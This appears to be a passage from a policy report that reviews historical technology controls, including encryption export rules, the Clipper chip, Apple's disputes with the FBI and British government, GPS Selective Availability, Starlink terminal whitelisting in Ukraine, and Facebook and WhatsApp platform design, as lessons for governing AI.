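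Under the limit, American firms could either sell one weak product everywhere or maintain two versions, while foreign competitors offered stronger encryption. Many Americans also used the weak version of Netscape because it was easier to download. The rules created a security problem that remained after they ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the short keys that companies had added for export two decades earlier.

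### PGP and the Clipper chip

A single programmer could give away encryption that large companies were not allowed to export. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer and peace activist in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that combined RSA with a conventional cipher to protect email and files. He hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged communications companies to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed. A friend posted the program on American bulletin boards and internet newsgroups, and it soon spread abroad.

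Zimmermann also came into conflict with the developers of RSA. MIT had patented the algorithm, and its inventors' company objected that he had no licence to use it. The dispute made businesses wary of PGP but did not stop individuals from using it, and the patent did not apply outside the United States. In 1994 MIT began distributing a licensed version of PGP for non-commercial use.

The criminal investigation was more serious. In 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not apply the same controls to printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program. The investigation worried Zimmermann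 for three years, but neither he nor the government could recall the copies, so he could not have kept PGP from any particular user even if he had wanted to.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to offer people strong encryption while keeping access for the police. The Clipper chip, meant at first for telephones, used an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Its method, called key escrow, worked as follows:

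1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held half of a copy, and neither half was any use without the other.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation.
3. Each chip sent out a short block of data containing the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key, along with its serial number.
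4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect the two halves from the agencies, rebuild the permanent key and recover the temporary one.

Few people wanted to buy a phone on these terms. Foreign customers had no reason to trust a device when two American agencies held its keys. The cipher was secret, so outside experts could not properly check it, and the stored keys would be an attractive target for thieves and spies. Civil liberties groups objected that the government was building the means for mass surveillance. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could use something else, such as PGP.

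In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the escrow. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a code of only 16 bits, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took an average of 65,536 attempts. The test equipment could do this in under an hour. The user could then use the strong, government-designed encryption with a block that was useless to the police. The flaw embarrassed the government, but the lack of buyers did more to end the project, which the government had abandoned by 1996. Because other encryption was not banned, the design could serve the police only if customers chose it.

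### Why the export rules gave way

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and the source code for an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help. The next year a federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and then that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. An appeals court panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999.

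The appeals court withdrew its ruling that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Another court had already sided with the government against Phil Karn, an engineer who had permission to export a book of cryptographic code but not a disk containing the same code. In April 2000, three months after the government relaxed the export rules, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the rules were valid.

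The administration relaxed the export rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control. It also let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys, a condition it dropped in 1998. In September 1999 it announced a much larger change, which took effect in January 2000. Companies could now sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could post open source code after notifying the government.

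Strong encryption had been circulating abroad since 1991, so its availability there cannot by itself explain why the government agreed to relax the export rules in 1999. PGP had not made the export limit pointless, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for several years the rules kept that encryption weak for foreign customers. The courts added pressure, and the 1999 announcement came four months after the Bernstein ruling, which suggests the ruling may have influenced it. But a defeat over source code would not necessarily have freed companies to export finished programs, which were the most valuable part of the trade.

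Industry lobbying was probably the main reason the export rules were relaxed. By 1999 a bill to relax them had more than 250 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. Online shopping had also given ordinary businesses a reason to care about encryption. The change gave software companies much of what they wanted, though the government kept reviews, notифications and bans on sales to certain countries. Foreign products and free code made the lobbying persuasive, because companies could say that the rules were costing them sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it. The government had still delayed strong encryption in mainstream exports for most of a decade, which had some value for its interception of foreign messages.

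Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI that is both widely accessible and very risky. Experience in the 1990s supports that advice, since the export rules worked better against companies that wanted to obey the law than against people with a copy of the code.

### End-to-end encryption

The academics and programmers had won the right to distribute strong encryption, but most people still relied on companies that held the keys. Lavabit, an American email service, advertised its privacy, and its customers included Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013. That summer the government obtained an order for the key that protected all the service's traffic. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, wanted to protect his customers and resisted, but because the company held the key, the government could compel him to hand it over. He eventually did, and then closed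 the company.

With end-to-end encryption, the use condition that only the participants may read a conversation no longer depends on the provider's good intentions. Users' devices create and keep the private keys, and the provider's computers carry only scrambled messages. A provider that receives a court order can hand over what it has, but it cannot make the messages readable. Nor can it do so if its owner changes its mind or sells the company to someone less scrupulous. WhatsApp finished introducing this design in April 2016, when it had about a billion users, almost none of whom had to understand keys or know they existed. PGP had required much more effort and had never become nearly as popular.

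The protection has limits. A provider may still know who contacted whom and when. Police can seize an unlocked phone, and any participant can show a message to someone else. The provider usually writes the app as well, so a future owner could issue an update that sends out copies of messages before encrypting them. The design therefore protects messages already sent much better than future ones. Encryption does not prevent a bad update, though security researchers might notice one, especially if it went to everyone.

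A provider that cannot read messages also gives a dissident, a bank and a child abuser the same protection. It can close an account after a complaint, and WhatsApp, without reading messages, could limit how often people forwarded them, but a provider cannot reserve the encryption for people it approves of. Clipper was an attempt to make that distinction with warrants, and it required someone to keep a spare key. Hannigan pointed out that Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website, also serves both kinds of user. He called it invaluable to dissidents and journalists but said that crime now made up most of its traffic. A company that releases a downloadable AI model also cannot choose its users, although for a different reason.

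Supporters of end-to-end encryption generally answer that a spare key cannot be made safe, because anyone who steals it, or lawfully controls it under a worse government, gets the same access as the police. Hannigan rejected mandatory back doors and weaker encryption, but thought technical experts could find ways to help with particular cases. He said openly that he had no method to offer. This leaves the hardest part of the dispute unresolved, because the police want access to particular people's messages and end-to-end encryption protects everyone's messages in the same way.

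### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone issued by the county, but could not unlock it. Since 2014 Apple had designed its phones so that even Apple could not bypass the passcode.

The phone imposed increasingly long delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write special software that would remove these obstacles and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. At about 80 milliseconds per guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions.

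Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every similar iPhone and that other authorities would soon demand the same help. The order also revealed a gap in the design. Apple did not hold the passcode, but it controlled which system software iPhones would accept. If Apple had been unable to supply the software, the FBI would have had no reason to seek the order.

No court settled the question. In March the government withdrew its request because an outside company had found a way into the phone. A few weeks earlier, another magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case, but his decision did not bind other courts. Apple kept its condition in that it never wrote the software, but the FBI still read the phone.

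Apple resisted the FBI where its design had limited what it could do, but it had already handed over older backups from the same phone. Those were on iCloud, its online storage service, and Apple could decrypt them because it held the keys.

### The British order to Apple

In 2022 Apple also offered to give up most of those iCloud keys. Under an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, only the user's own devices hold them. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a secret "technical capability notice", an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain the ability to help with authorised surveillance. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, court documents described a requirement to provide access under a warrant to data protected by the new setting, and to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable".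 The requirement covered users worldwide.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain on 21 February 2025, as TechRadar's *We will never build a backdoor* (2025) reported that day. Apple said that ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and device backups, would lose the option of end-to-end encryption there. Fifteen others, such as passwords and health records, stayed end-to-end encrypted by default, as did Apple's messaging and video calls. The protection for messages is incomplete because an ordinary iCloud backup can include the key to a user's stored messages.

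Apple and two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, brought separate challenges at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases. The US government also helped Apple. President Trump compared the British demand to something "you hear about with China", and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October 2025, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed.

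By then the Financial Times had reported a second notice, issued in September. It applied only to British customers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. American pressure seems to have protected Americans without changing the position of British users. Apple began a new claim in July 2026.

Secrecy made it difficult for Apple to lobby. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal's judges, quote a letter in which two members of Congress say that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice-president and attorney general, but not Congress. The tribunal confirmed in the same judgment, on 19 November 2026, that the government had given Apple a notice. Officials appeared to have already briefed newspapers about the notice, so the tribunal rejected the argument that confirming it would harm national security. The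 contents remain secret, and the tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Reporters have disagreed about whether Apple complied. Computer Weekly wrote that Apple had withdrawn the feature instead of complying. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, considered the withdrawal effectively compliance. Both are partly right. Apple says it has never built a back door, but new British customers now store backups under keys that Apple holds, so the authorities can obtain them with a warrant. Withdrawing a feature in one country could not have satisfied a demand for worldwide access, but it comes much closer to satisfying a notice limited to British users.

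The government says Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". It also argues that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide such matters. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple questions whether the 2016 act lets ministers regulate at all the security features a company offers. If the government wins, it could prevent companies from offering this design in Britain, even without an outright ban on encryption.

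Apple cannot turn off Advanced Data Protection for people who already use it, because it does not have their keys. It can only tell them to turn the feature off themselves or lose the use of their iCloud accounts. Twenty-one months after withdrawing the feature, Apple had not set a deadline for them to do this.

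## GPS: a deliberately degraded signal and how users corrected it

The US military could change the GPS signal at any time because it still ran the satellites, whereas Phil Zimmermann could not recall a copy of PGP. For most of the 1990s, the military deliberately made the civil signal less accurate. Users found a way to remove most of the error without breaking any code.

### How a receiver finds its position

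At least 24 GPS satellites circle the Earth at a height of about 20,000 kilometres, and each broadcasts the time and details of its orbit. A receiver compares the time a signal left the satellite with the time it arrived, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

With a perfect clock, a receiver could fix its position from three distances. Ordinary receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. But this error is the same for every satellite, so a receiver can work it out by using a fourth one, as Weeden (2025) explains in a history of GPS policy. Each satellite gives the receiver an equation:

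ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light, and b is the error in the receiver's clock. Four satellites give four equations, which are enough to find the receiver's position (x, y, z) and its clock error.

A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the military cannot tell who is using the civil signal or cut off one user while still serving others.

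### The civil signal, the military signal and the added error

The satellites broadcast a civil signal that anyone can use and a more precise, encrypted signal for the armed forces. The designers expected accuracy of about 100 metres from the civil signal and 10 metres from the military one. But early tests showed a much smaller difference, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon first chose 500 metres, then announced in June 1983 that it would allow 100.

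The US military limited the accuracy of civil GPS with Selective Availability, which deliberately added errors to the civil signal. It varied the satellites' clock signals by small, unpredictable amounts, and could also make the satellites broadcast slightly false details of their orbits. Military receivers held keys that let them remove both errors. With these errors, about 95 per cent of the positions a civil receiver calculated were within 100 metres of its true location. According to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), the military originally called the technique "accuracy denial" and renamed it as civil use grew.

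A Pentagon memo told the designers of GPS in 1973 to consider civil users, and the Defense Department announced civil access in 1981. Many histories nevertheless trace civil use to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House offered to let civilian aircraft use GPS once the system was working. Weeden found no record that the offer changed any policy, but it mattered later because officials who wanted better civil service kept citing it in arguments with the military.

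### How differential correction works

Selective Availability had a weakness, which was that two receivers close together picked up almost the same error from each satellite. If one of them already knew where it was, it could measure the error and tell the other. Engineers call this differential GPS. It works as follows, with made-up figures for one satellite:

1. Surveyors fix the exact position of a ground station. From this position and the satellite's broadcast orbit, the station calculates that the satellite is 21,400,000 metres away.
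2. The station times the satellite's signal and gets 21,400,045 metres, which is 45 metres too far.
3. The station broadcasts a correction by radio, telling receivers to subtract 45 metres from their distance to that satellite.
4. A ship nearby measures 21,412,345 metres to the same satellite, subtracts 45 and gets 21,412,300. It corrects its distances to the other satellites in the same way, then solves the four equations.

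The correction soon goes out of date. Defence and transport officials had agreed limits on the added error, which the National Academies published. The error could change by up to 2 metres a second, so a correction that was ten seconds old might be wrong by 20 metres. Stations therefore also broadcast how fast the error was changing. That rate could itself change by no more than 19 millimetres per second, each second, which leaves an error after ten seconds of at most

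½ × 0.019 × 10² = 0.95 metres

False orbit details were harder to correct over long distances, because two receivers far apart see a satellite from different angles. Wide-area systems therefore also sent corrections for the orbits.

The National Research Council reported that by 1995 commercial and government correction services offered accuracy of close to a metre in most populated parts of the world. This was better than civil users could have got from an undegraded signal alone, because the corrections also removed natural errors, such as delays in the upper atmosphere.

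Some of the services that corrected the GPS error came from the same government that was adding it. The Coast Guard was building a network of radio beacons for ships, and the Army Corps of Engineers planned its own stations. The Federal Aviation Administration was developing the Wide Area Augmentation System, which would send corrections to aircraft by satellite. The Pentagon considered that system a threat to national security, but transport officials thought it would make flying safer and more efficient.

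### The Gulf War

The Pentagon switched on Selective Availability, a deliberate error in the civil GPS signal, on 25 March 1990. It set the error to zero less than six months later, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. It had too few military receivers, so many American troops were using civil ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*, some had brought their own and others had been sent theirs by their families. The error stayed off until 1 July 1991, and the military removed it again during the first operations in Haiti in 1994.

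Selective Availability was meant to give American forces an advantage in war, but in the Gulf it would have handicapped them. The military controlled the satellites, so it could correct this quickly. But the added error was the same all over the world, so removing it for American soldiers also removed it for the Iraqis.

### The reviews of 1995 and the policy of 1996

Defence officials told the National Research Council that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civil signal than bother with corrections, and that American forces could jam or destroy any correction stations nearby. The first argument had some force, since most people use whatever is easiest. But the Council's committee answered that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also manage differential GPS. A small station took less than an hour to install and would be hard to find if it broadcast at low power in short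 bursts.

The committee also pointed out that Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, had no deliberate error, and that 100-metre accuracy was enough for a chemical attack on a city. It recommended setting the error to zero immediately and, after three years, giving up the ability to restore it. It said American forces should instead jam the civil signal wherever they were fighting.

RAND, advising the White House, agreed about the need for jamming but wanted a slower change. In *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) warned that other countries would build alternatives if the United States became an unreliable provider. But their full report, *The Global Positioning System*, recommended keeping Selective Availability until the military had shown that it could block both GPS and the correction services.

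President Clinton's policy was closer to RAND's advice. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) committed the government to ending the deliberate degradation within a decade, with a yearly review from 2000, and required the Pentagon to find other ways of preventing hostile use. Until then, the error mostly affected people, such as hikers and drivers, who had not bought a second radio to receive corrections.

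### Why the practice ended in 2000

Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the GPS signal on 1 May 2000, effective that night. Errors of up to 100 metres fell to between 10 and 20, and existing receivers needed no changes. Because the decision came almost six years before the deadline, people immediately looked for hidden motives. Aviation Today collected theories that the White House wanted to undermine Europe's planned Galileo satellite navigation system, win support at a radio conference starting the next week, or help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign.

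Officials gave a military explanation for ending Selective Availability. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that the only obstacle had been the need for a way to deny GPS to an enemy in one region. He had asked military planners in December 1998 for a plan to end Selective Availability. The last convincing test of regional jamming took place around February 2000, and the planners recommended the change that month. Money admitted that the change would be welcome at the radio conference but said this was not the motive. Another official said foreign systems were "not really a driver".

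Officials would probably have denied commercial or diplomatic motives in any case, but the dates support much of Money's account. He had asked for the plan before Europe formally began the Galileo programme in 1999. But the Pentagon's report was not due until October, so the White House could have waited. Weeden's history suggests that foreign competition was one reason for the early date, but doesn't document the connection.

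Commerce and foreign rivals had more influence on the 1996 promise than on the exact date. By 2000 more than four million receivers were in use, and officials expected sales of GPS equipment and services to reach $8 billion that year, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Manufacturers wanted a more accurate signal because it would help them sell more receivers. According to Lopez, the 1995 study for Congress found that the deliberate error made foreign governments doubt America's commitment to providing GPS. Weeden adds that some American officials hoped to discourage rival systems so that the whole world would depend on one controlled by the US military.

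These pressures would all have been weaker if Selective Availability had still worked. The government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* acknowledged that the spread of differential services was a factor in the decision. Users had made the restriction much less valuable to the military, while everyone without a correction receiver still got less accurate positions.

If the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal in order to stop Galileo, it failed. Europe wanted its own system, and American attempts to dissuade it strengthened support for the project. A more accurate signal could not resolve European concerns about who controlled it, especially since the Pentagon could still restore the error. The Pentagon did not do so after the September 2001 attacks or during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

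In 2007 James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who chaired the government's advisory board, said he "cannot conceive any scenario in which SA has any credibility today", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). That September the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without SA. *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, says this made Clinton's decision permanent and removed a source of uncertainty for civil users. Because of that uncertainty, makers of aviation equipment had to keep software to handle an error that the satellites no longer broadcast.

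### Encryption, jamming and receiver limits

Encryption of the military signal has lasted much longer than the deliberate error. A ground station that knows its own position can use it to measure the error in the signal, but not to find a secret key. Encryption also stops an enemy from imitating the military signal to mislead American receivers. The National Academies recommended keeping it for both reasons, even though it made some scientific and surveying work more expensive.

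Encryption also made it practical for American forces to jam the civil signal over a battlefield while navigating by the military signal on another frequency. This was still difficult in 1995 because most military receivers had to find the civil signal first. The military later developed a separate signal, called M-code, that would keep working while its forces jammed the civil one.

European officials then planned to put Galileo's protected signal on top of M-code, so that the Americans could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the U.S. deputy defense secretary, asked several European defense ministers to intervene. Some agreed with him, but they did not control Galileo. The United States and the European Union settled the matter only in 2004, when Europe agreed to move its signal. The United States could change GPS as it liked, but it needed another developer's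 agreement to keep its ability to jam Galileo's signal without jamming its own.

Jamming also affects everyone in the area, including hospitals and airliners, and other countries can do it too. Weeden cites a group of pilots and operators that found false satellite signals affecting more than 1,500 flights a day in 2024, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. Weeden also argues that the Pentagon had little incentive to strengthen civil signals against attack while it wanted to be able to block them itself.

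American rules also require a licence to export civil receivers that are designed for aircraft and can give positions when travelling faster than 600 metres a second, over twice the speed of an airliner. Kim (2022), in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, attributes this limit to an international agreement on missile technology. The controls Kim lists set no altitude limit. A manufacturer can avoid the speed control by making its receiver stop working above 600 metres a second.

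This restriction has been easier to maintain than the old 40-bit limit on exported encryption. Few ordinary customers need to navigate at that speed, so manufacturers lose little by complying, and because other countries have agreed to similar controls, a foreign competitor has less to gain. But a country that can build its own receivers can leave the limit out, and many drones and cruise missiles fly too slowly to be affected. The export rules also cover some antennas that resist jamming. Weeden criticises these controls for making it harder to protect civil users.

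### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has much finer control over Starlink, its satellite internet service. Each Starlink terminal has to transmit as well as receive, and each has its own identifier. SpaceX can therefore refuse service to a single terminal, much as an AI company can close one customer's account when it runs the model on its own computers.

Ukraine began using Starlink soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and SpaceX at first controlled military use partly by limiting where the service worked. In September 2023, Musk wrote that SpaceX had received an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, had said in February 2023 that the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control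 drones. Ukraine had to accept SpaceX's decisions on these points even though it was fighting for its survival.

Location-based limits worked less well against Russia. SpaceX said in February 2024 that it did no business with the Russian government or military and that Starlink did not work in Russia. But Russian troops obtained terminals and used them in occupied parts of Ukraine. Both armies were using the service along the same front, and a terminal's identifier did not show which side held it.

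Russian drones made the problem urgent. On 25 January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, reported that Russia might be using Starlink on its long-range Shahed attack drones. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, explained that drones with terminals were dangerous because they flew low, resisted jamming and let a distant operator steer them in real time.

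On 1 February Musk said that Russia's unauthorised use had been stopped, according to *Starlink registration*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.net. Even so, Ukraine and SpaceX then introduced a "whitelist" that allowed only registered terminals to work in the country. Owners had to supply the terminal's identification number. Civilians could register at local government offices and businesses could register online. Military units used a separate secure system, and The Record reported that they did not have to disclose their account details. As a precaution, even approved terminals would work only when they were stationary or moving slowly. SpaceX could change this speed limit without touching the equipment, unlike the limit in GPS receivers.

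SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reported that this contributed to worse communications among Russian units. Beskrestnov said it had caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces, but he had helped promote the scheme and so had reason to stress its success. Some legitimate users evidently lost their connection for a time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* told people whose registered terminals were not yet working to allow up to 48 hours. It also said that terminals used by Russian forces in occupied territory had already been blocked.

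SpaceX could technically disable individual terminals from the start, but it needed the Ukrainian government to tell it which ones to leave on. If Russian troops capture a registered terminal, or persuade somebody in Ukraine to register one for them, it may keep working until someone reports it. Russia can also look for other ways to communicate, and Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the country can replace Starlink.

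## Social media: developer terms and product design

SpaceX can disconnect a single Starlink terminal, and social media companies have at least as much control over their users. They run the service on their own computers, so they can close an account, withdraw a feature or change what a billion people see. But they earn most of their money from advertising, which brings in more when people spend longer on the service, so a limit that protects users may reduce the company's income.

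### Cambridge Analytica and the Facebook data

In the early 2010s Facebook let outside firms build quizzes, games and other apps that could collect information about their users and their users' friends. Facebook's rules forbade app makers to sell this information or pass it to data brokers, but the company did little to check whether they complied. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted to a British parliamentary committee in 2018 that Facebook had not read the terms of the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

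The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, set out how the data got away in a complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019):

1. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, already had an app on Facebook. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. This made Kogan an attractive partner for Cambridge Analytica, which planned to sell voter profiles to American political campaigns.
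2. In June 2014 Kogan's new company agreed to supply personality scores to SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica. He converted his old research app for the purpose, and it kept its exemption.
3. That summer a survey company recruited Americans, who received a few dollars for answering questions and letting the app read their Facebook profiles. Half of them refused at first. The organisers then added a promise that the app would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", although it did collect their Facebook IDs.
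4. The app also copied the names, birthdates, locations and "likes" of their friends, who had never used it.
5. Kogan used the survey answers to train a program that predicted personality from likes alone. He scored the friends as well, and the partners matched the results to voter records.

About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, and it took data from 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 per user. In 2018, Facebook estimated the worldwide total at up to 87 million people.

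Kogan broke Facebook's rules when he passed the data to SCL. After newspapers reported on the project in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone who had the data delete it, and both Kogan and SCL certified that they had. But the FTC alleged that people still held some of the data, or models built from it. Facebook had no way of searching their computers. It did not tell the affected users until Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, went to the press in 2018.

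Closing the interface restricted apps much more than the contract did, because an app cannot copy data that Facebook does not send. But the one-year grace period covered nearly the whole project, and Kogan's company finished handing over the data in May 2015. As with Andrew Lewis's hybrid viruses, a single delivery was enough for the developer to lose control.

In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about a month's revenue, for breaking a 2012 order on privacy. Engadget's *Facebook will pay $5 billion fine for Cambridge Analytica data breaches* (2019) reports that the company also had to accept a new 20-year order that required a privacy committee of directors and an outside assessor. The FTC alleged that Facebook had misled users about their privacy settings and done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. The second charge suggests that Facebook's weak enforcement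 extended beyond one dishonest researcher.

The data probably did not swing an election. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. But the effect on elections matters little in judging Facebook's use condition, because the company had promised users control over their data and relied on app makers' honesty to keep that promise.

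### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014, relied on design to limit the spread of rumours because end-to-end encryption prevented it from reading messages and removing false ones.

In 2018 mobs in India killed people after false stories about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. The Indian government demanded action, and that July WhatsApp began limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, to five in India and 20 elsewhere. In January 2019 it extended the limit of five to all countries. It later began marking messages that had been forwarded many times with a double arrow, and in April 2020, during the covid pandemic, it limited forwarding of these messages to one chat at a time.

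A chat could be a group of up to 256 people, so small changes in the limit had large effects. The table shows the most people a user could reach with a single forward.

| Chats allowed at once | Most people reached |
|---|---|
| 256 | 65,536 |
| 20 | 5,120 |
| 5 | 1,280 |
| 1 | 256 |

The user could still repeat the forward, or copy the text into a new message, but that took more effort.

WhatsApp (2020) reported that its earlier limits had cut total forwards by 25 per cent worldwide. Within weeks of the one-chat limit, it announced a 70 per cent fall in "highly forwarded" messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures come from the company and count forwards of every kind, including jokes and prayers. They do not measure how many people stopped believing a rumour, or whether anyone was safer.

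In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested whether forwarding limits stop a rumour or only slow it down. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections and tracked 784,000 different images. They then simulated a rumour spreading like an infection through the links between groups. A user who saw the message was "exposed" and had some chance of becoming "infected", which meant forwarding it to as many groups as the limit allowed.

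In the simulation, a limit of five slowed the spread at least tenfold compared with the old maximum of 256. But a catchy enough message still reached the whole network, because many people belonged to several groups and passed it from one to another.

A delay can still be useful. About 80 per cent of the images in the study disappeared within two days, so people may stop sharing a slower rumour before it reaches most users, and fact-checkers get more time to respond. According to the study, the limits would not be enough against a professional campaign that keeps producing alarming material. The data came only from public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private, and the study did not test the one-chat limit, which came later.

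The limits somewhat reduced activity on WhatsApp but barely reduced its income, because it carried almost no advertising at the time. Similar restrictions would have put more income at risk at Facebook and Instagram.

### The 2020 election experiments

Facebook and Instagram choose and rank the posts in each user's feed. Many critics blamed this ranking for political division, and in 2020 the company that owns both platforms let outside academics work with its staff to test the idea. Volunteers agreed to have their feeds changed at random, or to leave the platform for a while, and answered surveys about politics. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what the papers reported.

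*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) tested a feed that showed the newest posts first. A separate paper by Guess and colleagues tested removing posts that friends had reshared. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) tested a feed with about a third fewer posts from people and pages that shared the user's politics. All three changes lasted three months around the November 2020 election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott et al., 2024) compared people paid to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote with people who deactivated for only one week.

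| Change | Participants | What people saw or did | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Less time on the platforms, more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources; less uncivil language on Facebook | No detectable change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | 23,402 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No detectable change in polarisation, but people knew less about the news |
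| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | More posts from the other side, less uncivil language | No detectable change on eight measures |
| Six weeks away | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Less online political activity among those who left Facebook | Almost no change in polarisation |

The companies could evidently change very precisely what people saw and how long they stayed, but changing what people believed was much harder. The newest-first feed, which critics had often proposed as the remedy, also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources.

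Ranking may still matter to politics. The experiments lasted three months, a short time compared with the years people had already spent on Facebook, and people also encountered the election everywhere else. Each experiment changed the feeds of only a small number of users, while their friends, and the politicians and publishers who wrote for them, carried on as before. If Facebook changed everyone's feed, publishers might write differently.

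Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group's ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought the research was rigorous but called it "independence by permission", because the academics depended on the company to tell them what data existed.

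A later experiment did change attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 campaign. The extension, which didn't need X's cooperation, moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down for ten days. This shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a scale of 100. The effect was small, but it came from targeting one kind of post, while the 2020 experiments had made broader changes.

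### What Facebook's ranking rewarded

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would change its feed ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Facebook's ranking system gave each post points for the reactions it was predicted to receive. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A post likely to get 100 likes and no comments would score 100 points, while a post likely to get ten likes and start an argument with five substantial comments would score 160. The second post would rank higher, although nobody at Facebook set out to favour arguments.

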